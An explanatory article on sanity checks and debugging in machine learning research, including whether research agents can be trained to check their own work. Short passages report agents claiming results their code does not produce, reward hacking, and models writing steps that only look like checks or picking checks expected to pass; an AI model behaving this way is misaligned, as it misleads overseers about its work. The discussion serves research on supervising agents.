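# Sanity checks and debugging in machine learning research, and whether AI agents can be trained to do them well

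## What a sanity check is and why machine learning needs them

A sanity check is a quick test that a researcher runs before trusting a result, and that should fail if something basic is wrong. Machine learning needs such checks because a program that learns a task from examples, instead of following hand-written rules, will often run to the end and print a believable score despite a serious mistake. Language models now plan and run machine learning experiments too, which raises the question of whether they can learn to check their own work well.

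Colour photographs give a simple example of such a mistake. A computer stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, but the order varies between software libraries. OpenCV, a common image library, puts blue first by default, while TensorFlow and PyTorch, the main toolkits for building neural networks, put red first. Dakkak, Li and colleagues (2020), in *MLModelScope*, tested several well-known image classifiers on the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection, with the colours in the wrong order. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 77.38% to 63.21%, and VGG16's from 73.23% to 59.17%. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories would score 0.1%, so a classifier that scores 63% seems to work and perhaps need some tuning. Accuracy probably stays this high because swapping red and blue leaves the shapes of most objects intact, so only images that depend on colour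 are misclassified.

Smaller faults are even harder to spot. Skipping a cropping step lowered the same ResNet50's accuracy by about 1.5 points. *ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) found that a wrong brightness scale could lower the accuracy of classifiers on phones by up to 20%, though the picture only looks washed out and the program raises no error. Engineers can take weeks or months to trace such a problem. The paper also notes that researchers spend months competing for a few percentage points of accuracy, so an unnoticed fault can easily have a larger effect than the improvement under study.

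An error that lets code run and return plausible numbers is usually called a silent failure. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) describes silent bugs similarly, as wrong computation without a crash, a hang or an error message.

### Why a finished run is weak evidence

In ordinary programming, mistakes are often easy to notice. If a programmer passes a word to a function that needs a number, for example, the program stops. Programmers lose much of this protection when they train a neural network.

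A model contains many adjustable numbers called weights. The training program takes a small group of examples, called a batch, from the training data and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct ones. It then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next batch. After training, the researcher scores the model on test data, which was kept out of training, to see whether what the model learned also works on new examples.

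Training lowers the loss using whatever is available, including the programmer's mistakes. Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) describes a programmer who mirrors images left to right to add variety to the training data but forgets to mirror the labels. The network can still work rather well, because it can learn to recognise mirrored images and mirror its own answers. In another of his examples, an off-by-one error gives a model the item it has to predict as part of its input, and the loss will probably be lower than in a correct program.

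A line of probability makes the point exact. After a check passes, the odds that a fault is present are

odds after = odds before × P(pass | fault) / P(pass | no fault).

Code with a silent failure runs about as reliably as code without one, so both probabilities of "the code ran" are roughly 1. The fraction is then also about 1, and the odds stay about the same. A finished run rules out faults that would have crashed the code, but it gives no information about silent ones.

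A falling loss is not much better evidence that a model is training correctly. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check the training of large language models. The system found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five newly released models. Of these, 32 were silent, and at least 16 of the silent ones occurred in runs that had followed their recipe and trained stably to the end. In one case, the loading code swapped the rows and columns of weight matrices throughout the model. The matrices were square, so checking their dimensions could not reveal the error. The loss started at 17.08 instead of the 1.48 that a correct load gives, but it then fell as expected, and the run passed its convergence checks.

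Amazon's finding that half of all problems were silent is not a general rate, because the team was looking for such faults in brand-new models with immature support. Other counts are lower. In a survey of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks, cited by Wen and colleagues, 24.3% gave incorrect results without a crash. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a checking tool for PyTorch, examined 28 reproduced bug reports, of which 13 raised an error, 9 were silent and 6 turned out to be questions. Collections of reported bugs probably undercount silent failures, since somebody has to notice a bug before reporting it. In the small PyTorch sample, six of the nine silent bugs were in the code surrounding the model. In one of these, the program shuffled the inputs and the labels independently of each other.

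### What counts as a sanity check

A sanity check is quicker than rereading every line of the code or rebuilding the experiment from nothing, though those would also catch some of these faults. Reiter (2025), in *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, recommends spending an hour or two looking by eye at some of the data, model outputs and evaluation results, and stopping at anything strange. A student once showed him a simple model with 100% accuracy on a difficult task, and he told the student that the test answers had probably leaked into the model's training. In another case, two different systems had identical scores because of a bug in the code that prepared their outputs for scoring.

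In both cases the person had an expectation that the result could violate. An equally simple check would have caught the transposed weights at Amazon: comparing the first loss value with the one that correctly loaded weights give. Passing a check like this makes one kind of mistake less likely, but not other kinds. Reiter claims only that an hour or two of looking finds many problems.

Timing matters because errors found late waste more computing time. Failures during model evaluation made up 24% of 400 sampled program failures on one Microsoft computing platform but used 81% of the GPU time spent on all 400, according to a study that Wen and colleagues cite.

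Sanity checks differ from unit tests, which check whether a function returns what its author specified. In the colour example, the image library delivers blue first, as its documentation promises, and the classifier handles red-first images correctly. Both would pass their unit tests, because the fault is in how they are combined. Karpathy similarly complains that the possible errors in training are logical ones and very hard to unit test. Unit tests are still worth having because they catch errors such as a wrong formula in a small function, but passing all of them is little evidence that the experiment measures what the researcher thinks it does.

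A replication tests whether a result holds when someone repeats the work. If that person reruns the same code on the same photographs, the swapped colours give 63.21% again, and the fault stays hidden. Someone who writes the code afresh has a good chance of finding it, but that takes many times the work. When Reiter and his collaborators tried to reproduce experiments from five papers, they found code bugs, reporting errors or similar problems in every one. Five papers is a small sample, but it suggests that the original researchers miss a lot.

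Peer reviewers decide whether a claim is worth accepting by weighing the argument, the novelty and the evidence in the paper, and they mostly assume the reported numbers are correct. A reviewer might well ask why a ResNet50 scores only 63%, but a new model has no familiar score to compare against.

Debugging is the search for the cause of a failed check, and it works best when each step can rule something out. Wen and colleagues give a good example, in which a training job on eight machines failed with an out-of-memory error and the logs didn't show which operation was responsible. The failed memory request was enormous, and the rows of text were longer than in an earlier run that had worked, so the search focused on operations whose memory use grows faster than row length. A test on a single machine reproduced the error in about three minutes, which ruled out communication between machines.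 Reading the code then turned up a candidate, and a formula for its memory use matched all 16 logged requests exactly. In their system, every such search ends by identifying the check that would catch the problem next time with the least effort, so debugging also produces new sanity checks.

### Research agents and the record they leave

A research agent is a language model with tools that plans, codes, runs and reports experiments with little human help. Such agents face the same silent failures as human researchers, and they produce results faster than people can check them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 such systems, a few of them older or from neighbouring sciences. It found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces that a reader would need to reproduce a run. The survey calls this difference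 a verification gap.

An agent's trajectory is the full record of its run, including the reasoning it wrote, the commands it issued, their outputs, the files and the final report. Trajectories are long. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 800 trajectories by running eight pairings of a model and a software harness on 100 research tasks. The average run took 92 steps.

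Developers can train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as the accuracy of the classifier the agent built, while a process reward depends on how the agent did the work, such as whether it looked at any images after loading them. Accuracy is easy to compute, but scoring how the agent worked usually takes a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, and a judge, which is a model that applies the rubric.

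Research quality is hard to reward because research often has no answer key. Fei and colleagues set 100 tasks, and in 70 of them the agent had no way to tell from the environment whether it was getting closer. Sanity checks are easier to grade than the research around them. They are "supervisable" in the sense that a supervisor who does not know the right answer can still tell from the agent's trajectory whether it did this part of the work well. Suppose an agent's classifier scores 63%. The supervisor may not know what the score should be, but the trajectory still contains evidence of whether the agent displayed a few images or looked up a published score for the same model, and of what it did when it found its own score was 14 points lower.

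The final report is a poor place to look for this evidence, because an agent may claim a result that its code does not produce, or describe a method that it never ran, and only the logs and code would show this. Fei and colleagues compared two automated judges with human experts on 50 trajectories. The first judge read the transcript in a single pass. The second could open the files and run code, and worked through a rubric stage by stage. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the first judge reached 0.53 and the second 0.75. The judges differed in method as well as in access, so access to the files may not explain the whole gap. The researchers had also refined their categories on the same 50 trajectories, which probably inflated both figures. The human experts found it much easier to agree on some failures, such as a code file that contradicts the report, than on others,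 such as poor judgement about what to investigate.

### Supervising process and supervising outcomes

The standard case for supervising process is *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit. They place machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers optimise the whole system for its final results. At the other, they break the task into steps that people understand and supervise each step directly. Their example of relying on process is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan, even though they hadn't watched similar telescopes unfold. Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to prefer process. It works for long tasks where nobody can wait for the outcome, or where there is no outcome to measure. It also gives a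 system less chance for reward hacking, which means raising its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) provides some experimental support. It found that a reward model, the component that scores a model's answers, was much more reliable in mathematics when its training feedback covered the individual steps, though OpenAI said it did not know how far this would apply beyond mathematics. One reader of Ought's essay on the Alignment Forum doubted that process-based systems would last, since whoever maintains them will feel strong pressure to optimise for the final metric.

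The main worry is that a model can learn to write steps that only look like checks. Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument assumes a supervisor who judges whether each step is the right thing to do. If training instead rewards steps for looking like checks, a model can game the reward by imitating them. Models may already write some reasoning of this kind. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 1,704 suspect steps in 314 pieces of model reasoning, and in none of the 314 did the model's committed answer change during those steps. The paper interprets this as empty continuation rather than active checking, which is plausible, but a sound check that finds nothing wrong would also leave the answer unchanged. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), by contrast, when models checked an intermediate step and explicitly corrected it, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. Both findings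 concern written reasoning, where a model can announce a check with almost no effort. In an experiment, the agent has to run something, and the output can contradict it. This makes imitation harder, but an agent can still choose a check that it expects to pass.

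## Checks that the training code works

A check can only fail if the researcher knows beforehand what a correct result looks like. For training code, a researcher can often work out the loss of an untrained network, what a network should learn from blank images, and how well it should do on two examples it has seen hundreds of times. Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* starts such checks before there is any network and then adds one part at a time, so a failure usually comes from the newest part.

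Software can run several of these checks automatically. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) presented a tool that tests a program before, during and after training. *torchtest2* runs 18 checks in about a second on a typical model. To measure what such checks catch, its developer inserted 17 kinds of silent bug into 103 working models, and later into 191 models that had not been used to build the tool. The results can help quantify some of the older advice.

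### Raw data, the first loss value and blank inputs

The first check is to inspect the training data, which needs no neural network. Karpathy spends hours scanning thousands of examples, and has found duplicates and corrupted images and labels this way. Reiter describes a doctoral student who was considering a shared task, a competition in which several teams work on the same data. She read some of the data and found that much of it made no sense, so she and Reiter agreed that taking part would waste her time. Reiter also notes that around 10% of MMLU, a set of questions widely used to compare language models, was wrong.

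Reading examples finds common faults much more reliably than rare ones. If a fault affects a share p of the examples, the chance that it appears in a random sample of n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 50 examples, this is 92% for a fault in one example out of 20, but only about 40% for one in 100. Sorting the data helps find rare faults. Karpathy sorts by whatever he can think of, such as the size or number of annotations, and finds that the extreme cases almost always reveal a bug. But looking at files on disk doesn't show what the program does to them afterwards.

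The next check is to measure the loss before any training. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct category. An untrained network with ten equally common categories should give each a probability of about 1/10, so the loss should start near −ln(1/10) = ln 10 ≈ 2.30. A different value often points to the mistake. A start near 6.91, which is ln 1,000, suggests that the network still has the 1,000 outputs of an ImageNet model. A start near 74 with a batch of 32 suggests that the code adds up the 32 losses instead of averaging them.

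When some categories are more common than others, the researcher can set the network's initial predictions to match their frequencies. If there are ten negative examples for every positive one, Karpathy sets the output layer to predict a probability of 0.1 at the start, which gives an initial loss of about 0.3 instead of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Otherwise the network spends its first steps learning only that positives are rare.

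This check misses every mistake in the labels, because an even spread of probabilities gives a loss of 2.30 whichever category is correct. It also raises false alarms. *torchtest2* found that EfficientNet and MNASNet, two image classifiers in PyTorch's standard vision library, start with a loss two to six times the expected value when they have ten categories. The library's default starting weights make the networks overconfident, which is a questionable choice but doesn't stop them from training. For an already-trained model, the researcher needs to compare the loss with that of a correctly loaded copy instead of ln 10, as with the transposed weights at Amazon.

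Another check is to replace all the inputs with zeros and train again. A network trained on zeros can learn only how often each label occurs, so it should do worse than one trained on real inputs. If the two do equally well, the second network is not using its input, perhaps because the loading code returns blank images. This check misses some bugs, though. A network that receives only half of each image, or whose input accidentally contains the answer, will normally still beat one trained on zeros.

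### The single-batch test

The best-known check is to train on one tiny batch until the network has memorised it. Karpathy uses as few as two examples. In *Lecture 7* of the Full Stack Deep Learning course, Tobin says the test catches "an absurd number of bugs" and that the error should get arbitrarily close to zero. Lightning AI's *Deep Learning Fundamentals* sets a looser standard of 90–100% accuracy on the batch.

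Suppose a classifier has ten categories and the batch contains four photographs. The researcher turns off any random changes to the images, trains on this batch alone for a few hundred steps, and expects the loss to fall from about 2.30 to nearly zero. A loss of 0.01 means the network typically gives the correct label a probability of 99%, since e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.99. If the loss doesn't fall that far, the network may be too small, so Karpathy adds layers or filters before concluding that there is a bug. He also plots the predictions next to the labels to check that they match.

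When the test fails, the way the loss behaves narrows down the cause. The table below combines Tobin's list of symptoms with the fuller list in *DNN Troubleshooting*, a set of online notes. It also gives the corresponding values for these four photographs. The gradient is the set of numbers showing how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The optimiser is the part of the program that uses the gradient to adjust the weights.

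| What the loss does | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Stays at 2.30 | The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, is zero or tiny; the optimiser holds the weights of another copy of the model; no gradient reaches the weights |
| Settles near 1.46 | The code turns scores into probabilities twice |
| Settles near 1.04 | The network ignores the photographs and has learned only how common each label is |
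| Rises steadily | The loss or the gradient has the wrong sign |
| Explodes or stops being a number | A logarithm, exponential or division goes out of range; the learning rate is too high |
| Jumps up and down | The learning rate is too high; the code pairs photographs with different labels at each step |

Half of the labels are "dog" and a quarter each are "cat" and "ship". Without using the photographs, a network can do no better than predict those shares, which gives an average loss of ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 4 ≈ 1.04.

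The value of 1.46 comes from one of Tobin's five most common bugs. The softmax function turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. PyTorch's cross-entropy function already applies softmax, but programmers often add another softmax at the end of the network. The network's best possible output is then 1 for the correct category and 0 for the other nine, which the second softmax turns into a probability of e/(e + 9) ≈ 0.23 for the correct category. The loss therefore cannot fall below −ln(e/(e + 9)) ≈ 1.46. It still starts at 2.30, so checking the first loss value doesn't reveal the bug.

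This bug also shows why the pass mark matters. The loss still falls from 2.30 to 1.46, a drop of 37% that looks like learning on a plotted curve. In the experiments for *torchtest2*, the single-batch test counted as passed if the loss fell by at least 10% within 100 steps. With this lenient mark, the test caught 24% of the inserted bugs in the first group of models and 22% in the second, and it missed a real double softmax bug from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. The tool's own version requires the loss to fall *to* 10% of its starting value. It caught another real bug that the lenient version missed, in which a programmer had frozen a model's new output layer together with the old layers. The test as Karpathy and Tobin describe it would therefore probably catch more than 22–24% of the inserted bugs.

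A stricter threshold would not catch all of the missed bugs. The lenient test caught 98% of the cases where the gradient became NaN and 89% of those with a learning rate of zero, which affect the whole network. It caught none of the cases where the program never used one of the layers, and only 5% of those where the optimiser lacked the last layer's weights, because the other layers can usually memorise a few examples on their own. A more direct check is to take one training step and compare every weight before and after. An older library that does this caught 82% of both kinds of bug.

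Failing the single-batch test is therefore much more informative than passing it. About 2% of the healthy models in the first group also failed. Using these figures in the odds formula from the previous section, a failure multiplies the odds of a bug by about twelve, while a pass lowers them by only about a quarter. If the odds started even, the probability of a bug would rise from 50% to about 92% after a failure and fall to about 44% after a pass. The exact numbers depend on the lenient mark and the mix of inserted bugs, but failing a stricter test would probably still be more informative than passing it.

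The test misses some mistakes no matter how low the loss has to go. It doesn't catch wrong labels, because a network can memorise the label "ship" for a photograph of a cat as easily as the correct one. For example, if the code shuffles photographs and labels separately and then keeps the resulting pairs, the network memorises the wrong pairs. The test also misses leaked answers, which make memorising even easier. It never runs the code that scores the model on test data, so it can't catch mistakes there.

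### A way to set the test up wrongly

Language models need a more careful version of this test. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In training it predicts each token from the correct preceding text, but in use it has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. A training loss near zero therefore shows that the model can predict the next token in a memorised text, but not that it can write out the text unaided. Computing the training loss also doesn't test code that runs only during use, such as the rule for when to stop.

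People usually run the single-batch test without regularisation, a group of techniques that make memorising harder. Tobin recommends removing it if the loss gets stuck. One of these techniques is dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at every training step. In June 2026 an engineer described two text-generation projects in which testing without dropout had misled both people and AI coding agents. The training loss fell almost to zero, but the text that the models generated for the same examples was still clearly imperfect. Switching dropout back on, at about 10%, recovered most of the missing quality. Coding agents had tended to assume at once that small mistakes were adding up as the model continued from its own output, and to start rewriting the training procedure.

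Two projects without published measurements are weak evidence that dropout helps in general. The argument for testing generation directly is stronger because it follows from how these models work. The engineer's version of the test uses about 1,000 examples, to include long texts and unusual characters. It allows 5,000 to 10,000 training steps and scores the text the model writes by itself. A batch of two examples is still a faster way to find a wrong sign or a frozen model, so it makes sense to run the small test first and the larger one before an expensive training run.

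### Following the data through the network

Karpathy next checks the data again just before it enters the network, because the program may have resized, cropped, mirrored and rescaled an image since reading it from disk. He turns the numbers that the network is about to receive back into pictures and looks at them with their labels. He says he has lost count of how often this has revealed a problem. It would immediately expose photographs paired with the wrong labels, as well as the swapped colours from the first section, which would make faces look blue. A wrong brightness scale is harder to see, since some plotting software adjusts the brightness before drawing, so it helps to print the smallest, largest and average values as well.

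A bug can also mix data from different examples inside the network. Training code processes a whole batch in one operation, and a programmer can easily confuse the dimension that separates the examples with another one. The network usually still trains, because it learns to ignore the data from other examples.

Gradients can find this error, because they also measure how much an output would change if an input changed slightly. The researcher temporarily replaces the loss with the sum of the outputs for example i, which can be called sᵢ, and computes its gradient all the way back to the inputs. If xⱼ stands for the input of example j, then

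∂sᵢ/∂xⱼ = 0 for every j ≠ i,

while for j = i the gradient should not be zero. A language model has a similar rule for positions in a text. The output that predicts token t may depend on tokens 1 to t − 1 and on nothing later. This catches the off-by-one error in which a model receives the token that it has to predict.

Tokens reach the program as whole numbers, which have no gradient, so *torchtest2* instead replaces one example in the batch with a copy of another and checks that the outputs for the remaining examples stay the same. This check found a bug in GCViT, an image classifier in the widely used timm library. One line of code repeated data from two images in the order 0, 1, 0, 1, but the rest of the code expected 0, 0, 1, 1. As a result, the model's outputs for an image changed by up to 0.01 depending on which other images were in the batch, compared with an average output magnitude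 of 0.21. Nobody could have seen this in the loss or the accuracy. When the developer deliberately added similar mixing to 94 models, the single-batch test caught none of the cases, while the full tool gave a new warning or failure for 83% of them.

Some models mix examples by design. CLIP learns by comparing every image in a batch with every caption, so it fails this check even when the code is correct. The check also detects only mixing between examples. If the code scrambles the pixels within a single photograph, each output still depends on the right example, so the check passes.

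### Debugging as hypothesis testing

A failed check often has several possible causes, and a researcher learns more from a test whose result depends on which one is responsible. If the loss in the single-batch test stays at 2.30, the researcher can run one training step, print the size of the gradient for each layer and see whether the weights have moved. If the gradients are normal but the weights haven't moved, the fault is in the learning rate or the optimiser. If there are no gradients, the fault is somewhere between the loss and the weights. Either result rules out half of the possible causes, while raising the learning rate and trying again tests only one.

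Karpathy states a concrete prediction before every step and investigates if it is wrong. He also fixes the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run, so that running the same code twice gives the same result. Then he adds one thing at a time, such as a second kind of input, and checks that each brings the improvement he expected. If someone changes the learning rate and the label code together and the test then passes, they can't tell which change mattered, and the other may have added a new bug.

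Copying settings from another project can introduce a second change without the researcher noticing. Many training programs lower the learning rate on a schedule, and a schedule written for a larger dataset can reduce it almost to zero before the model has learned much. For this reason, Karpathy keeps the rate constant until the very end of a project. Stevens (2024) warns in *Tips & Tricks for Training Neural Networks* that a falling learning rate also makes a model look as if it needs more training, because performance keeps improving until the last pass through the data, when at a constant rate it would probably have levelled off.

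When an old version of the code works and a new one doesn't, bisecting is the quickest way to find the change that broke it. If there are 16 changes between the two versions, the researcher starts by testing the version with only the first eight. If that version works, the fault is among the last eight changes. Otherwise, it is among the first eight. Each test halves the number of changes left, so four tests are enough to find a single faulty change.

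The same idea works inside a model if there is a trusted version to compare with. Tobin recommends going through an official implementation line by line and checking that both programs give the same output. He trusts unofficial versions less because almost all of those on GitHub have bugs. Comparing intermediate values is especially useful for training across many machines, where *TTrace* (2025) reports that programs with silent bugs can have loss and gradient curves similar to those of a correct program. Its system therefore compares the values inside the two programs. Doing the same sums in a different order can change the rounding slightly, so small differences are harmless. The system calculates how large rounding differences could become and treats anything larger as a sign of a bug.

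Starting small shortens all of these searches. Tobin suggests fewer than 200 new lines for a first version, not counting tested libraries, and a dataset that fits in memory. Even 200 lines may contain two or three bugs. Reiter expects research code to have more than one bug per 100 lines, since commercial code with extensive testing has about one. Karpathy first writes a slow version of a calculation with explicit loops, then replaces the loops with faster code one at a time, checking that the result stays the same.

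Automated checks are also most useful for comparing versions of the code. *torchtest2* gave a warning or a failure for 23% of the healthy models in its second group, and many of these reports were about deliberate design choices. A warning that first appears after a change is much better evidence of a mistake than one that was always there.

### Reinforcement learning and probe environments

Reinforcement learning is harder to debug than supervised learning because fewer checks have a known correct result. The agent produces its own training data by acting, so there is no fixed set of examples for it to memorise as a test, and a bug in one part of the program changes the data that all the other parts learn from. A falling loss also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is behaving better.

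*Lessons learned reproducing a deep reinforcement learning paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes this in unusual detail. Rahtz rebuilt a system by OpenAI and DeepMind in which one network learns from human preferences to predict rewards and an agent learns to earn those rewards. He expected the project to take three months, but it took eight. Getting the system to work even in a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version.

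Rahtz lost a couple of months to one bug. He had forgotten to normalise the images going into the reward-predicting network, so their values were not on a standard scale. The network's accuracy looked fine, so he had no obvious reason to suspect it. Then he gave the system the difference between successive video frames instead of the frames themselves, and it worked much better than it should have in such a simple environment. He asked why the gain was so large, realised that subtracting frames removes the background, and from there suspected the scale of the pixel values. Another time, he corrected a real mistake in his dropout code and training stopped working, although the network's accuracy looked exactly the same. A better or worse score is therefore not enough to show whether a change has made the code more correct.

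Rahtz's runs took up to ten hours. Trying the first idea that comes to mind is sensible when a test takes seconds, but at one test per night, a handful of guesses can take a week. He learned to spend up to an hour, and sometimes several days, listing possible causes before starting a run, and to log which question each run was meant to answer. He also asked himself before each run how surprised he would be if it failed. If he wouldn't be very surprised, he imagined what had gone wrong, fixed it and asked again. He regretted ignoring small oddities, such as a slow decline in the number of frames processed per second, which was the only visible sign of a bug he missed for several months.

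Much shorter tests use probe environments, which are tiny artificial tasks where the programmer knows exactly what a correct agent will learn. AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, the documentation of a software library, provides a set of them and recommends a blog post by Andy Jones on the same subject. The environments add one requirement at a time. In the simplest, the agent always gets the same observation and a reward of 1, so the part of the program that estimates future reward should learn to predict 1. If it doesn't, the fault is in the loss used to train that part, because nothing else affects the result.

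In the second environment, the reward depends on what the agent sees, so the estimate has to use the observation. The third adds discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives one step later should have a value of 0.99. The fourth gives the agent a choice of actions but always the same observation, which tests the part that chooses actions. In the fifth, the best action depends on the observation, so both parts have to work together. AgileRL's example code allows 1,000 learning steps for four of the five environments and 3,000 for the one with discounting, which is very little compared with a ten-hour run. The programmer can use the first environment that fails to narrow down where the bug is, much as with bisecting.

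Passing all five probes is weaker evidence, for the same reason as with a single batch. The probes are so small that they miss bugs affecting only large images or long tasks. Rahtz's code might well have passed despite its missing normalisation, because observations of a few small numbers hardly need rescaling. PyTorch's *Debugging RL* recommends also testing on small standard problems with a known best score, and then watching the agent act, since an agent can get an excellent learning curve by exploiting a bug in a video game. It also warns against copying tricks from image classification. Mirroring a picture of a cat doesn't change its label, but mirroring a game's screen may change the right action from "left" to "right".

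### Language-model experiments

Many experiments with language models involve no training. The researcher sends questions to an already trained model, extracts the answers and scores them. There is no loss to check, so errors tend to be in the prompts or in the code that processes the model's output. The hour or two of inspection that Reiter recommends is therefore best spent following a few questions from prompt to score.

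A prompt template is the fixed text that a program wraps around each question, including the markers that show a chat model where the user's turn ends. A mistake in the template can lower a good model's scores without causing an error message. Researchers can catch such mistakes by converting the final list of tokens back into text and reading it, just as they would look at images right before they enter the network. This reveals missing markers, questions cut off by a length limit and examples pasted in twice, which the template file doesn't show.

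Programs also add padding tokens to short questions so that all questions in a batch have the same length, and a mask marks the tokens the model should ignore. *torchtest2* found three models in a major library, YOSO, MRA and CPM-Ant, that don't use the mask, so the padding changes their predictions. A researcher can test for this by running a few questions one at a time and then in a batch. With random sampling off, the answers should be the same apart from rare differences due to rounding.

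Scores also depend on the parser, the code that picks the answer out of the model's response. In one of AgileRL's probe environments for language models, the model moves along a line by writing 1 for left, 2 for stay or 3 for right, and the parser takes the first valid digit in the response. If a model wrote that it was at position 2 and would therefore choose 3, the parser would record "stay". The model would appear unable to navigate, and only someone who compared its responses with the recorded actions would see why.

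The grader, which decides whether an answer is correct, can also accept wrong answers. Another of AgileRL's environments tests whether the model uses its input by showing it a digit that determines whether the correct reply is 1, 2 or 3. But the environment gives full reward if the correct digit appears anywhere in the response, so a model that always writes "1 2 3" earns full reward without reading the input. Some of AgileRL's accompanying scripts also measure exact matches, which would reveal the problem. Removing the question from the prompt would reveal it too, because the reward would stay the same.

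A researcher can test a parser and grader without a model by writing a dozen responses by hand and comparing the program's scores with their own. The responses should include correct answers in awkward wording, wrong answers that mention the right one, an empty response and one that stops halfway. The researcher still needs to read real responses afterwards, because models phrase answers in ways nobody thought of. It helps to read responses marked correct as well as those marked wrong, since a grader that is too lenient will mark some wrong answers correct.

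## Checks that an improvement is real: baselines, tuning and seeds

Most machine learning papers claim that a new method beats a baseline, which is a simpler or existing method. This claim can be false even if the code has no bugs and passes every check in the previous section. The new method can score much higher because the researcher put too little effort into the baseline or got a lucky result with the new method.

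### What makes a baseline strong

A strong baseline is the best simple or existing method for the task, tuned with the same effort as the new method and evaluated in the same way. A baseline that falls short on any of these points makes the new method look better than it is.

A strong baseline needs a good implementation as well as a good method, because implementations of the same method can perform very differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) tested three public implementations of TRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on a simulated animal that has to learn to run. With the same network size, the three averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points over five runs each. A researcher who used the third as a baseline would have found it much easier to beat than the first.

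Tuning means searching for good hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate or the size of the network. In the same set of experiments, an algorithm called PPO averaged 2,201 points with two layers of 64 units each and −1,180 points with layers of 400 and 300 units.

Unequal tuning can make one of two equally good methods look better. Suppose both methods' scores under randomly chosen settings follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the researcher tries 50 settings for the new method and five for the baseline, the best of the 50 will be about 2.25 points above average and the best of the five about 1.16. The new method then seems 1.1 points better. Repeating the runs won't reveal the problem, because the settings chosen for the new method really are better than those chosen for the baseline. The baseline would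 show the same gain if the researcher tried 50 settings for it too.

Research on optimisers shows how much tuning can matter. New optimisers for language models are usually compared with AdamW, the standard choice. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine things to tune before AdamW counts as a strong baseline, including the learning rate, its schedule and the batch size. It also warns against running a new optimiser with AdamW's settings and concluding that it is worse. When *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tuned 11 optimisers fairly, most of the claimed advantages over AdamW disappeared. The best alternatives were still faster, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion weights. The ranking also often changed during training, so stopping a comparison early could pick the wrong winner. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*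 (2025) also tuned 11 methods, however, and found a group that beat AdamW for some lengths of training.

Using a baseline's published settings saves time, but those settings may not suit the new task. *SIMIT* (2026) presents a way for models that handle images and text to improve themselves without labelled answers. The researchers report that the settings published for rival methods transferred poorly to other models and benchmarks, so they tuned every method, including their own, on the same 50 labelled examples per benchmark and with the same search budget. This is a good standard for other papers, and readers can check whether a paper meets it from a table of the settings tried.

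### What an ablation adds

A fair comparison can show that a new method is better without showing why. New methods often change several things at once, so researchers run ablations. They remove one part of the method, repeat the experiment and measure how much the score falls. Suppose a method combines a new loss function with longer training and beats the baseline by 2 points. If removing the new loss function lowers the score by only 0.1 points, the longer training probably produced most of the gain, and the baseline should be trained for longer too.

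An ablation can also test whether a method wins because it has more hyperparameters to tune. Turning off two components of *SIMIT* removed all seven hyperparameters of one stage, and the method still gained 4.35%, more than any of the tuned methods in that comparison.

Ablations can make a part of a method look more or less important than it is. The reduced method may need different settings, so if it isn't retuned, its score can fall for reasons unrelated to the missing part. If two parts do similar jobs, removing either one alone may change little even though removing both would lower the score a lot. Many ablations also report differences of a few tenths of a point, which can easily be due to chance.

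### Neural recommenders and fluid equations

Reviews of two research fields show how often weak baselines have mattered. The first covers recommender systems, which suggest films, products or articles to users. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 papers on neural recommenders from four leading conference series and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. They compared these seven with simple baselines, most of which suggest items similar to those a user already likes, or items that similar users like. They tuned each baseline by trying 35 combinations of settings. Six of the seven neural methods often lost to these baselines. The seventh clearly beat them, but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method from 2011.

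On the Epinions dataset, a neural method put the correct item among its top five suggestions for 42% of users, while suggesting the most popular items to every user did so for 54%. The original paper hadn't included this baseline.

Another neural method beat the best simple baseline by 50% on the train-test split published with it. Item popularity in that test set looked very different from what a random split would give. When Ferrari Dacrema and his co-authors split the data randomly, as the method's paper had described, the method's top 20 suggestions included 18.4% of the relevant items, compared with 29.1% for the best simple baseline and 18.5% for ranking items by popularity alone.

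Weak baselines also spread from paper to paper. Several later papers used one of the seven methods, neural collaborative filtering, as their state-of-the-art baseline, although simple methods beat it on one dataset and a linear method beat it on the other. A new network that beats neural collaborative filtering may therefore still be worse than methods from years earlier.

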